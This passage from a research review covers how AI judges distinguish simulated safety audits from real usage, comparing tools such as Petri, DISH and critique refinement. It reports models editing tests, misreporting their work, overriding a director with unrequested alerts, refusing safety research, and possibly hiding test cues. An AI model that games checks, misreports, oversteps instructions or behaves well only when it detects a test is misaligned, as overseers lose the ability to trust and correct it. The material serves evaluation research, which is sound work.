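| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

Newer models did better within every closed family, but the Anthropic figures don't separate age from size. Haiku is the company's small model, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 came out in the same month. The OpenAI and Google figures are better evidence of a trend.

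About three-quarters of the test transcripts are chats, and many are exam-style questions that hardly resemble product use. The overall AUROC is therefore a poor measure of how recognisable a particular agent environment is. In a comparison of 13 tests, the transcripts from Petri looked least like tests, but 62% of GPT-5.4's answers about them and 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's still indicated a test.

The answers depend heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 almost always said the likely motivation for some of the benchmark tasks was to get practical work done, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a benchmark. Models also disagree about what counts as evidence. One task asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and warned that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the warning as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that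 real work gets reviewed too.

Li and colleagues therefore choose the questions separately for each judge. Using a fifth of the transcripts, they try every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 and keep the one with the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over the fixed set, although three judges gained nothing. No question was in every judge's best set, so a tester who uses the same questions for all models may conclude that a model lacks awareness when the questions were badly chosen for it.

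### The style of the model that wrote the transcript

A judge's score may also depend on the agent's writing style. To measure this, Li and colleagues had six models each judge real coding sessions written by all six. Sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41 on the scale from 0 (real) to 1 (test), those by GPT models 0.53, and those by Gemini models 0.60. All six judges rated the Opus sessions the most realistic, and they showed little preference for sessions from their own model family.

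This effect, mentioned earlier in connection with donated sessions, accounts for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. It should account for none, because all the sessions were real. If two testers use the same synthetic transcripts, the one who takes real transcripts from Opus will measure a higher AUROC than the one who takes them from Gemini.

Users of different assistants might ask for different things. To check this, the researchers cut each session down to the user's first message and the first reply, then had the judges replace that reply with their own. The share of variation linked to the original model fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. The ranking also reversed, with the requests made to Opus now looking the most test-like. The style of Opus's replies had offset this effect in the original sessions.

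Resampling, the basis of deployment simulation, does not remove the original model's effect. Li and colleagues replaced the last one to nine messages in each session with new ones written by the judge, and the original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, probably because the earlier messages keep its style.

The simplest remedy is to use real sessions from the judge's own model family. When there aren't enough, Li and colleagues rescale the scores of real transcripts from each family to match those from the judge's own family, and give the rescaled score a weight of 10%. This raised the AUROC by another 0.03 to 0.07, but part of that gain may be an artefact. Five yes-or-no answers allow only six scores, so many real and synthetic transcripts tie. The adjustment changes only the real transcripts' scores, and even a tiny reduction turns a tie into a correct detection.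 The AUROCs in the table above do not include this adjustment.

### Three measures on the same audits

Kissane and colleagues applied all three measures to 50 coding audits. In each, the auditor asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a failing test that no change to the code could satisfy, and told it not to edit the tests. The audits scored as more realistic on all three measures when the auditor had real deployment material to work with, but the measures differed in other respects.

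When Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts on a scale from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently labelled the first author's own Claude Code sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, so a small improvement in an audit might not change the rating. The win rate varied more smoothly because it averages over many pairs, which makes it more useful for comparing versions of an environment.

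Comparing transcripts in pairs does not remove a judge's bias, however. When Kissane and colleagues also paired real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 judged Claude Code sessions the most realistic and WildChat conversations with harmful requests the least. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A synthetic transcript of a harmful request may therefore be judged less realistic than a real coding session because of its subject, even if the environment is flawless. It should be compared with real harmful requests, which are also expected to win less than 50% of comparisons with ordinary sessions.

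The researchers tried to make the task harder by hiding one synthetic transcript among many real ones, but dropped this version for two reasons. Agent transcripts are long, so a large set was expensive and often exceeded the judge's context window. The judge could also pick out the synthetic transcript without recognising it as a test. In one set, it chose the audit partly because the audit was much longer than the WildChat conversations around it, although real sessions can be long and tests can be short. Using pairs reduces this problem, but the judge can still use a difference in length.

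### The order of the two transcripts

The judge's choice can also depend on which transcript comes first. Menon measured this in 2026 in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentoring scheme for new researchers. The study used ten synthetic transcripts from Petri (five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring) and ten real technical conversations from WildChat. Two judges compared every synthetic transcript with every real one, three times in each order.

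Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Putting the synthetic transcript second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

Other work suggests that position bias is common. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The judges chose the same position both times, and so contradicted themselves, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. The bias may therefore be worst for the most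 realistic environments.

Testing both orders and averaging prevents the bias from favouring either transcript, but it doesn't recover the comparisons that the bias spoiled. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript out of habit in a share *h* of pairs, and that its win rate in the remaining pairs is W₀. The average over both orders is:

W = h / 2 + (1 − h) W₀

If *h* is 40% and the judge is otherwise never fooled, the win rate is 40% with the synthetic transcript second, 0% with it first, and 20% on average. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the environment fools the judge one time in five. In this simple model, *h* equals the gap between the two orders, and habit contributes half that gap to the average win rate. For Opus 4.5, half the gap is 3.5 to 4.5 points and the average win rates were between 4.4% and 7%, so habit could account for at least half of its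 apparent mistakes.

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. Every real transcript had a higher average rating than every synthetic one, giving an AUROC of 1 and a win rate of 0% for the synthetic transcripts. But in direct comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 preferred the synthetic transcript in 28% to 45% of pairs, even after averaging over both orders. If it had scored the two transcripts in each pair independently, the two methods would have agreed.

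The separate ratings worked better here, although they had produced false alarms for Kissane and colleagues. The two results are compatible. AUROC depends only on how the sessions rank against each other, so a judge can rate many real sessions too low and still get a high AUROC if it rates most synthetic ones lower. Menon's sample was small and both judges came from Anthropic, so the size of the bias may differ for other models. But the study is a good reason to collect ratings as well as pairwise choices.

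### Choosing the real transcripts

A win rate depends as much on the real transcripts as on the synthetic ones, so the two sets should ideally involve the same kinds of task, scaffold and model, and have similar lengths. Tasks are the easiest to match. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had Petri build an audit from it, and compared the audit with the original session. Win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20% even with their best single method, so something other than the task was making the audits recognizable.

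Souly and colleagues made a similar comparison with older judges. On ordinary coding tasks, most judges did worse than chance, and the best identified the synthetic session 62% of the time. The two studies used different environments, so the difference in results may not be due to the judges. But a result near 50% applies only to the judges tested, so testers should repeat the measurement when a stronger model appears.

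The real transcripts used for comparison also need to include misbehaviour. Otherwise, if the synthetic agent sometimes misbehaves, the judge can use that to tell the two apart. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, therefore included ten sessions with known misbehaviour among their 30 reference transcripts. Their audits begin with part of a real coding session from *SWE-chat*, which an auditor then continues towards a situation such as a locked file. They kept the reference sessions separate from those used to start audits, so that no audit was compared with its own source.

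The original sessions won 43% of their comparisons against the same 30 references, and the audits won 42%. The audits fell eight points short of the theoretical 50%, but the real sessions fell short by almost as much. The audits' win rate was 1.2 points lower than the originals', with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.0 to +1.5 points. Cutting the transcripts to the same length made little difference, with the originals winning 45% and the audits 44%.

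This is a better design than a single comparison with 50%, but the result is less impressive than it looks. Each audit contains a large piece of the real session it is compared with, so the judge may have based both verdicts on the same text. Consistent with this, 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates was between sessions, and hardly any was due to the scenario or the model under test. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also lenient. With this judge, audits generated from scratch with Petri won 29% of their comparisons, against 1% to 14% in the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, although the scenarios and references were different. OpenAI's comparison of two endings to the same session is a harder test of the invented part.

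Every measure needs a result for real use, because none of them gives a clean zero or an exact 50% there:

| Measure | Real material | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a test | Harmful WildChat requests, answered by Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | About 1% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Mentions of a test | 100 coding sessions | One session | Lim and Neo |
| Mentions of being evaluated | WildChat prompts, answered by Qwen3.5-27B | 9.5% | *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* |
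| Probe questions | Coding sessions written by six models | About half of answers point to a test | Li and colleagues |
| Realism win rate | Ten coding sessions against 30 others | 43% | Lim and Neo |

Some of the mentions in the third row may be correct, since WildChat's users included people who were trying to break the chatbot's rules.

### Running the comparison and checking the judge

A tester should show every pair in both orders and publish the difference between the two orders along with the average. The judges should include the model under test, because only its suspicions could change the test result, and models from other companies that were not used to tune the environment. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, copies of the model under test criticise and select the auditor's messages, and another copy judges the resulting transcripts. The improvement may therefore be smaller for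 a judge with different standards.

The number of comparisons exaggerates the amount of evidence. Menon's 300 comparisons for each scenario involved only five synthetic transcripts, so one unusually bad transcript could lower the result by as much as 20 points. Lim and Neo correctly calculated their interval from the ten source sessions rather than the 90 audits. A claim of parity also needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference the tester cares about, because a result that is not significantly different from 50% may come from a sample too small to detect a difference.

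A tester can plant a known flaw to find out whether a judge is sensitive enough. For example, the tester could copy real sessions, replace the programmers' email addresses in the copies with example.com ones, and pair each copy with an unaltered session. A judge that can't pick out the altered copies would probably miss subtler flaws too. People should also check a sample of the verdicts. Ahlqvist and colleagues validated their count of voiced suspicions against 65 hand-labelled transcripts, but not their realism judgements.

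These measurements assume that the judge reports what it notices. A model trying to keep its tests recognisable could rate an obvious fake as convincing, and the tester would stop improving it. Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the judge answers honestly. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of models reasoning this way in their experiments, but they did not investigate it. Their method also lets the model under test influence the audit as well as the verdict.

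Planted flaws would expose a judge that hides every flaw, but not one that reports crude flaws and hides subtle ones. Judges from other model families and a trained classifier offer some protection, because they are less likely to hide the same things. It would also be a reason to investigate if a new model missed synthetic transcripts that its weaker predecessor recognised.

Reading the judge's internal activity would be a more direct check, but current methods aren't reliable enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The paper reports attempts to predict the symbol from the model's activity before the symbol appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activity into words, and a second model trained to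 answer questions about the first one's activity. None of these methods was consistently better than chance.

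## Experiments that add deployment material to simulated audits

When a judge recognises a session as synthetic, the tester may still not know which part of the environment to repair. Three studies from 2026 replaced invented parts of an environment with real ones and then measured its realism again. All three started from Petri, in which an auditor model invents almost everything around the target.

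### How Petri runs an audit

An audit starts with a seed instruction, often only a paragraph long. One seed has the auditor present the target as an assistant that works through a queue of small coding tasks, then announce that a new version is about to replace it. The auditor often rolls the conversation back after the target refuses or shows suspicion, so one audit may contain several branches. With some models, the auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply. A judge model then scores the transcript on about 40 dimensions, such as deception and flattery.

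*Petri*, Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of the tool's first version, reports a trial on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes the auditor as overloaded because it has to keep an imaginary company's files and staff consistent while deciding what to probe and when to apply pressure. Both jobs take up space in the same context. The auditor also improvises a different environment each time, so five runs of one seed resemble five different tests on the same topic.

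Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. The filter should catch only faults in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation. It should leave alone any unusual authority or contradictory goals that the seed's test requires.

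Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and moving the temptation to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the revised seeds reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the filter by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read those transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the temptation, which was now less prominent. A fall in misbehaviour after such a change may therefore mean only that the target didn't notice the opportunity.

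The filter can reject an implausible tool result, but it gives the auditor nothing real to put in its place.

### A scaffold modelled on Claude Code

In an April 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Souly and colleagues gave the auditor a fixed system prompt and tools they had modelled on Claude Code. Their scaffold also imitates how Claude Code manages long conversations, and its system prompt describes an imaginary version of Claude Code that Anthropic uses internally. The auditor could no longer invent a suspiciously convenient tool, but it still wrote the user's messages and the tool results.

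The researchers compared the institute's real Claude Code sessions with simulations based on summaries of those sessions, and with simulated sessions in which the target had an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research.

On ordinary tasks, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the 62% accuracy mentioned earlier, and the other judges did worse. But every judge found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real sessions, and the judges' reasoning often mentioned the sensitive, high-stakes work. Since the scaffold was the same for both kinds of task, this difference probably comes mainly from the task. The scaffold still made the sabotage scenarios seem less test-like. When Sonnet 4.5 compared them with versions from standard Petri, it picked the standard version as the more test-like 74% of the time.

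The design complicates the 62% result because Sonnet 4.5 was the agent in all the real sessions, while each judge was the agent in the simulated sessions it assessed. For every judge except Sonnet 4.5, the real and simulated sessions therefore also differed in the agent's writing style, which could have helped or misled the judge.

The study found no sabotage, so it can't show whether greater realism changes how often models sabotage research. An automated grader flagged a few sessions, but every one the researchers reviewed was a false alarm. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work, especially research meant to reduce a model's autonomy or its tendency to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the researchers with their own work, once when they asked it to format the descriptions of these scenarios. These two cases are anecdotal, but they show that the refusals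 also happen outside tests.

### Real prompts, tools and code

In March 2026, Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and advice on how to use them. The auditor could browse the library and copy or adapt whatever suited the scenario, instead of working within a fixed scaffold.

Their main experiment used the 50 coding audits described earlier, which came from five seeds and each included an impossible test. The audits tested for reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal criterion for success without doing the job, in this case by editing the tests. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. As judge, it compared the last branch of each audit with 25 of the first author's Claude Code sessions.

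The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real prompts and tool definitions helped substantially even without the codebases. The library contained code that suited these seeds unusually well, including a real bug from the plotting program Matplotlib. With less relevant code, the audits were only slightly less realistic, though the auditor was more likely to ignore the library and invent its own codebase. The library also made three kinds of ordinary coding task more realistic, including running a series of training experiments. This suggests that it made the simulated setting more realistic, rather than only making a strange request look normal.

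Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. In a repeat with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the rate rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large. These results are only weak evidence that realism makes no difference. With 50 audits in each condition and a hacking rate near 50%, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The seeds also told the auditor to try other phrasings if the target behaved well, so the rate partly measures the auditor's persistence. Even with the library, the judge identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. A model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain that a session is real might therefore have behaved the same way in both conditions.

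The library helped much less with the seed about replacing the assistant with a new version, where the target could edit the script that would shut it down. Even with the library, the win rate was close to 0%. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the target and a mixture of real transcripts for comparison, including WildChat conversations with harmful requests or vulnerable users.

They then rewrote the seed. The target now had a long research project instead of a queue of unrelated exercises, and it made real progress before the shutdown notice arrived at the end of an ordinary tool result. This raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the task was the main obstacle to realism. However, the rewritten seed also specified the text of the shutdown script and formatted the notice as an automatic reminder, so the 15-point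 gain can't all be credited to a more plausible task.

### Why better chat prompts were not enough

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real WildChat messages to imitate in five chat scenarios that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The auditor's messages became barely more realistic.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a companion post, describes a more elaborate attempt. The researchers collected opening messages from WildChat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each. They used these pairs to teach base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, to turn a description into a message. They trained some of the models further on the pairs and gave one model examples in its prompt. All of these models fooled a judge much more often than Haiku did when given the same descriptions.

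The auditor received one of these generators as a tool, so it could describe the message it needed, ask for several versions and send the one it preferred. Over 50 audits, the realism win rate of the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance. The win rate of whole conversations did not improve, because their stories still developed too neatly and their subjects resembled those of safety tests.

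A tester who checks only the opening message would therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. The generator can phrase a request the way people do, but the auditor controls what happens next and still follows a plan to test the target.

### Critique refinement

The auditor's later decisions are what Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to improve in September 2026. Their method, critique refinement, needs no library of real material. For each turn of the audit, it works as follows:

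1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation, the seed instruction and the draft, and explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor writes a revised version.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner becomes the draft for the next round.
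5. Several such chains can run in parallel, in which case their winners meet in a knockout tournament.
6. The auditor sends the overall winner to the target and discards the other drafts and the critiques.

In the invoice example, the auditor might draft a message that names the faulty function and lists the conditions for success. The critic might object that a programmer in a hurry wouldn't write that much, and the revised message might say only that the rounding test is failing.

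With *N* chains and *I* revisions in each, a turn requires N(1 + I) drafts, NI critiques and N(1 + I) − 1 comparisons. The main version uses four chains and two revisions, or 12 drafts, eight critiques and 11 comparisons before the target writes a single reply. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran it on 149 of Petri's seeds, with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and without rollbacks:

| Target and judge | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Cost per audit |
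|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 → $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 → $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 → $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 → $23.90 |

The costs come from smaller runs of 50 seeds and apply only if the software reuses repeated text efficiently. The researchers' own software did not, so they spent up to $79 per audit. Even at the lower prices, running all 149 seeds on Opus 4.8 would cost about $5,000 instead of about $215.

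Revising one draft repeatedly worked much better than writing many drafts and choosing among them. With 16 revisions in a single chain, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 9% to 34%, while extra parallel drafts without critiques barely changed it. A critique can point out a particular flaw to fix, but new drafts from the same auditor tend to repeat the same flaws. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary of the project, reports diminishing returns from more revisions, with the win rate generally rising linearly as compute rises exponentially.

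The targets also mentioned testing less often. One of the researchers rated transcripts without knowing which method had produced them, except for eight ratings made before blinding began. With critique refinement, the target seemed less aware of the test in 31 of 52 comparisons and more aware in four, and the other 17 were ties.

### Realism at the expense of the test

The easiest way to make an audit look like ordinary use is to leave out the test, so Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how well each audit followed its seed, from 0 to 1. To keep audits on track, they had already instructed the critic not to contradict the seed and had the auditor reminded halfway through to carry it out. Adherence still fell for every target, most of all for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73.

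To find the cause, the researchers took the ten seeds most prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 49% of its critiques mentioned the seed's specific aim, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to advise on high-stakes scenarios, which left the auditor's original plan intact.

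Drift doesn't explain all of the improvement. Win rates still rose among seeds where the refined audits followed the instruction about as closely as the standard ones. A tester who sees a higher win rate should still check adherence, because a session of routine work that never reaches the temptation would score very well on realism.

### Spending the money on longer audits

Critique refinement costs around 20 times the usual amount, so it should be compared with simply doing more auditing. The researchers gave standard Petri 235 turns instead of 30, re-enabled rollbacks and scored every branch separately. The typical audit of Sonnet 4.6 then had eight branches and cost somewhat more than critique refinement would cost with efficient software.

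The researchers used half of the real transcripts to pick the most realistic branch of each audit, then measured its win rate against the other half. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branches won 18% of comparisons, compared with 9% for standard audits and 28% for critique refinement. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the difference from standard audits was within the margin of error. Separate halves are important because a branch can rank first partly by luck. When the researchers chose and scored branches with the same transcripts, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose to 26%, nearly matching critique refinement.

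Longer audits were better at provoking misbehaviour, with the worst branch of each scoring higher for concerning behaviour than the refined audit. Part of this advantage came from branches that had strayed from the seed. Without those branches, the two methods were almost equal for Sonnet 4.6, at 0.36 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend using longer audits to find as much misbehaviour as possible, and using critique refinement when a tester worries that the model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

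### DISH: running the real scaffold

The same project includes DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), which extends the UK institute's idea. DISH runs the target model inside the real Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, whereas Souly and colleagues used an imitation of Claude Code.

Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains how the program and the auditor divide the work. The program starts in an isolated container with its own system prompt and tools. When the target calls a tool, DISH intercepts the call and passes it to the auditor, which writes the result as before. Only a few internal tools, such as the to-do list, actually run. These programs also automatically insert notes about the working directory, operating system and date. The notes would describe the container and contradict the auditor's story, so the auditor rewrites them before the target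 sees them.

DISH therefore makes the inputs more realistic, but not the tool responses. For example, if the target opens the file containing the rounding function, the tool's definition is real but the file's contents are invented.

On 24 coding seeds, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, from 1% to 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 2% for Opus 4.7. Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Adding critique refinement with four revisions gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. DISH alone did not reduce how often models mentioned testing. For Opus 4.7, the score for such mentions was 0.31 with DISH alone and 0.01 with critique refinement added.

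To check whether the judge was just recognising a familiar system prompt, the researchers removed the prompts, tool definitions and automatic notes from the transcripts and judged them again. Most of the targets kept their gains, but Gemini 3.5 Flash lost nearly all of its improvement. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's audits. The combined method still performed best, so its advantage doesn't depend on using the same model as critic and judge.

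The blueprint project plans in advance what DISH leaves to improvisation. Before the audit begins, language models write a story about a particular company and a possible act of sabotage, then a detailed plan of the files, tools, system prompt and user. In 80 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with these blueprints, the files were nearly the same from one run to the next, and the target never mentioned a test. With standard Petri, the target mentioned a test in three of 80 audits. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in four if the two methods did not differ, so the evidence for better consistency is much stronger than the evidence for greater realism.

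### Recreating real coding sessions

Most of the coding seeds describe unusual situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another server. To separate the surroundings from the task, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the 50 recreated Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier. They ended each original session before the user's next message, so that the original and its recreation each contained only one request.

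Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points across four Claude models. Combining the methods gave no consistent further gain. DISH helped three of the models but seemed to make results worse for Opus 4.7. The researchers repeated that comparison with other auditors and another wording of the seeds. On average, DISH's sessions won 13.6% of comparisons with the originals, and standard Petri's won 15.8%. But when Opus 4.7 compared the two kinds of simulation directly, it chose DISH's 59.2% of the time. The better of two environments can depend on what the tester compares them with, so realism evidently isn't a single scale on which every transcript has a fixed position.

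### Why misbehaviour rose in some models and fell in GPT-5.5

With critique refinement, the score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Each target helped to shape its own audits, so the audits might have changed differently for each one. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges rate the auditor's side of the transcripts and found much the same changes for every target. Harmful intentions became less obvious, pressure decreased, and the audits took longer to get to the point. The share of GPT-5.5's audits that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%.

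The conditions that lead to misbehavior differ between models. In the refined audits, Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests that looked legitimate, and the number of its audits that scored high for this behavior rose from four to 19. In one seed, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The standard audit's system prompt makes this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined audit, the system prompt reads like ordinary shop software and the user asks for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 returned a ranked list of vendors and objected only at the next turn.

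Opus 4.8 changed less in this respect, but it misreported its work more often. In one audit it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, but it had no email tool and had only saved a file. The number of audits with high scores for misreporting and similar faults rose from five to 14. The standard audits of the same seeds were too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in standard audits consisted largely of drastic steps nobody had requested. In a power station scenario, it found falsified emissions data and alerted the regulator. When a director ordered it to stand down and a false report was about to go out, it sent another alert. In the refined version, nobody ordered it to do anything, the plant manager was reachable and no emissions limit had been exceeded. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and referred the remaining question to management.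 Across all its audits, high scores for unrequested initiative fell from 13 to 5. It also complied less with harmful requests, because the refined audits no longer contained the blunt ones it had tended to obey.

These changes can't be attributed solely to hiding the test from the model, because critique refinement also changed what happened in the audits. Sonnet 4.6 may have helped the drug buyer because it no longer suspected a test, or because the request no longer looked like a drug purchase. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the request the same.

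DISH changes the scenario's content less, and its effects on behaviour were small. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most targets and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The largest increase was from 0.31 to 0.41, for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why the realism results differ so much

Near-chance detection in the UK institute's study seems to conflict with the low win rates in the later one. Part of the contrast comes from the way the studies report their results. An accuracy of 62% means that the judge took the simulated session for the real one 38% of the time, which is not far above the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues measured:

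| Study | Simulated task | Real transcripts | Judge | Simulation taken for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Tasks summarised from real coding sessions | The institute's Claude Code sessions | Opus 4.5 Preview, the most accurate | 38% |
| Kissane and colleagues | Repairs with an impossible test | One researcher's Claude Code sessions | Sonnet 4.5 | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, critique refinement | 149 Petri scenarios | WildChat and Claude Code | Four newer models, each judging its own audits | 6% to 26% |
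| Ahlqvist and colleagues, recreated tasks | First messages of real coding sessions | The same sessions | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Under 20% |

The 149 Petri scenarios are the least comparable with the institute's result, because most of them contain the kind of situation that made the sabotage scenarios recognisable. The recreated tasks are much closer, but the auditors had different information. The institute's auditor worked from a summary of the whole session, which may have shown how the work developed. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave their auditor only the opening message, so it had to guess the rest of the project.

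The choice of real transcripts also affects how often a judge mistakes a simulation for a real session. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each recreated session with all 50 originals, Sonnet 4.6 took the simulation for the real session in 33% of pairs with critique refinement. When they compared the same simulated sessions only with their own originals, the highest rate was under 20%. Matching transcripts begin with the same request, so the judge can compare how the two environments responded to it without being distracted by differences between the tasks.

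Judges differ even more. In one experiment, Haiku 4.5 mistook standard audits for real transcripts in 66% of pairs, Sonnet 4.6 in 12% and Opus 4.7 in 3%. Each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts differed, but the seeds and the auditor were the same. The institute's judges were all older than Sonnet 4.6. The institute could show its original transcripts to newer models to find out how much of its near-chance result was due to the judges and how much to a better simulation.

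## The cues that give synthetic settings away

A tester who wants to repair an environment needs to know which features gave it away. Conventional tests are very easy to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 trajectories from three sources: real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployment in which the model continued its own users' conversations, and six groups of conventional tests. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each trajectory and classify it as production traffic or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about the oversight process).

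| Setting | Called an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
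| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Memory of published benchmarks can't fully explain GPT-5.2's near-perfect recognition rates, because it recognised private benchmarks almost as often. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The rates therefore show how little these tests resemble product use, but not how well GPT-5.2 would detect a careful imitation of it.

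The 5.12% for simulated deployment is also less impressive than it seems, because the detector received nearly the same text in both conditions. The simulated conversations keep the real prefix, and the same model wrote the final reply in each case. With samples of 224,000 and 300,000, the gap between 5.12% and 5.38% is larger than sampling error should produce, but it favours the simulation.

### Sorting the cues

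A model's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence of which cues it used, because it may reach the verdict one way and justify it another. Changing one feature and checking whether the verdict changes is a better test. A judge's verdict may also differ from the agent's. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which adds shutdown requests to recorded sessions, warns that judges' scores reflect how a transcript looks to them and do not establish what the acting agent knew.

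| Cue | Example in the invoice session | Evidence that models use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and format | The request asks for the fix in solution.py | Strong: changing the format alone changes verdicts |
| Data that is too clean | Every file is short, relevant and well commented | Moderate: judges cite it, and do so less when the auditor has real code |
| Contradictory or invented tool results | An error on line 212 of a 90-line file | Moderate: judges cite it, and agents occasionally do |
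| Odd users | The programmer thanks the agent after every step | Weak: judges cite it, but agents rarely do |
| Convenient opportunities for misconduct | The agent finds a file that switches off its monitoring | Fairly strong: judges cite it most, and removing the conflict ended one judge's suspicion |
| Patterns across many transcripts | The same invented colleague appears in every test | Plausible only, except for a small effect of length |

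### Wording and format

Benchmark questions differ from real requests in layout as well as purpose, so a model that seems to recognise tests may only be recognising multiple-choice questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates layout from purpose using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and real chats. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on real requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on conversational prompts from a test dataset. Devbunova also trained a second probe on examples of all four types.

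| Prompts | Called evaluation by the usual probe | Called evaluation by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
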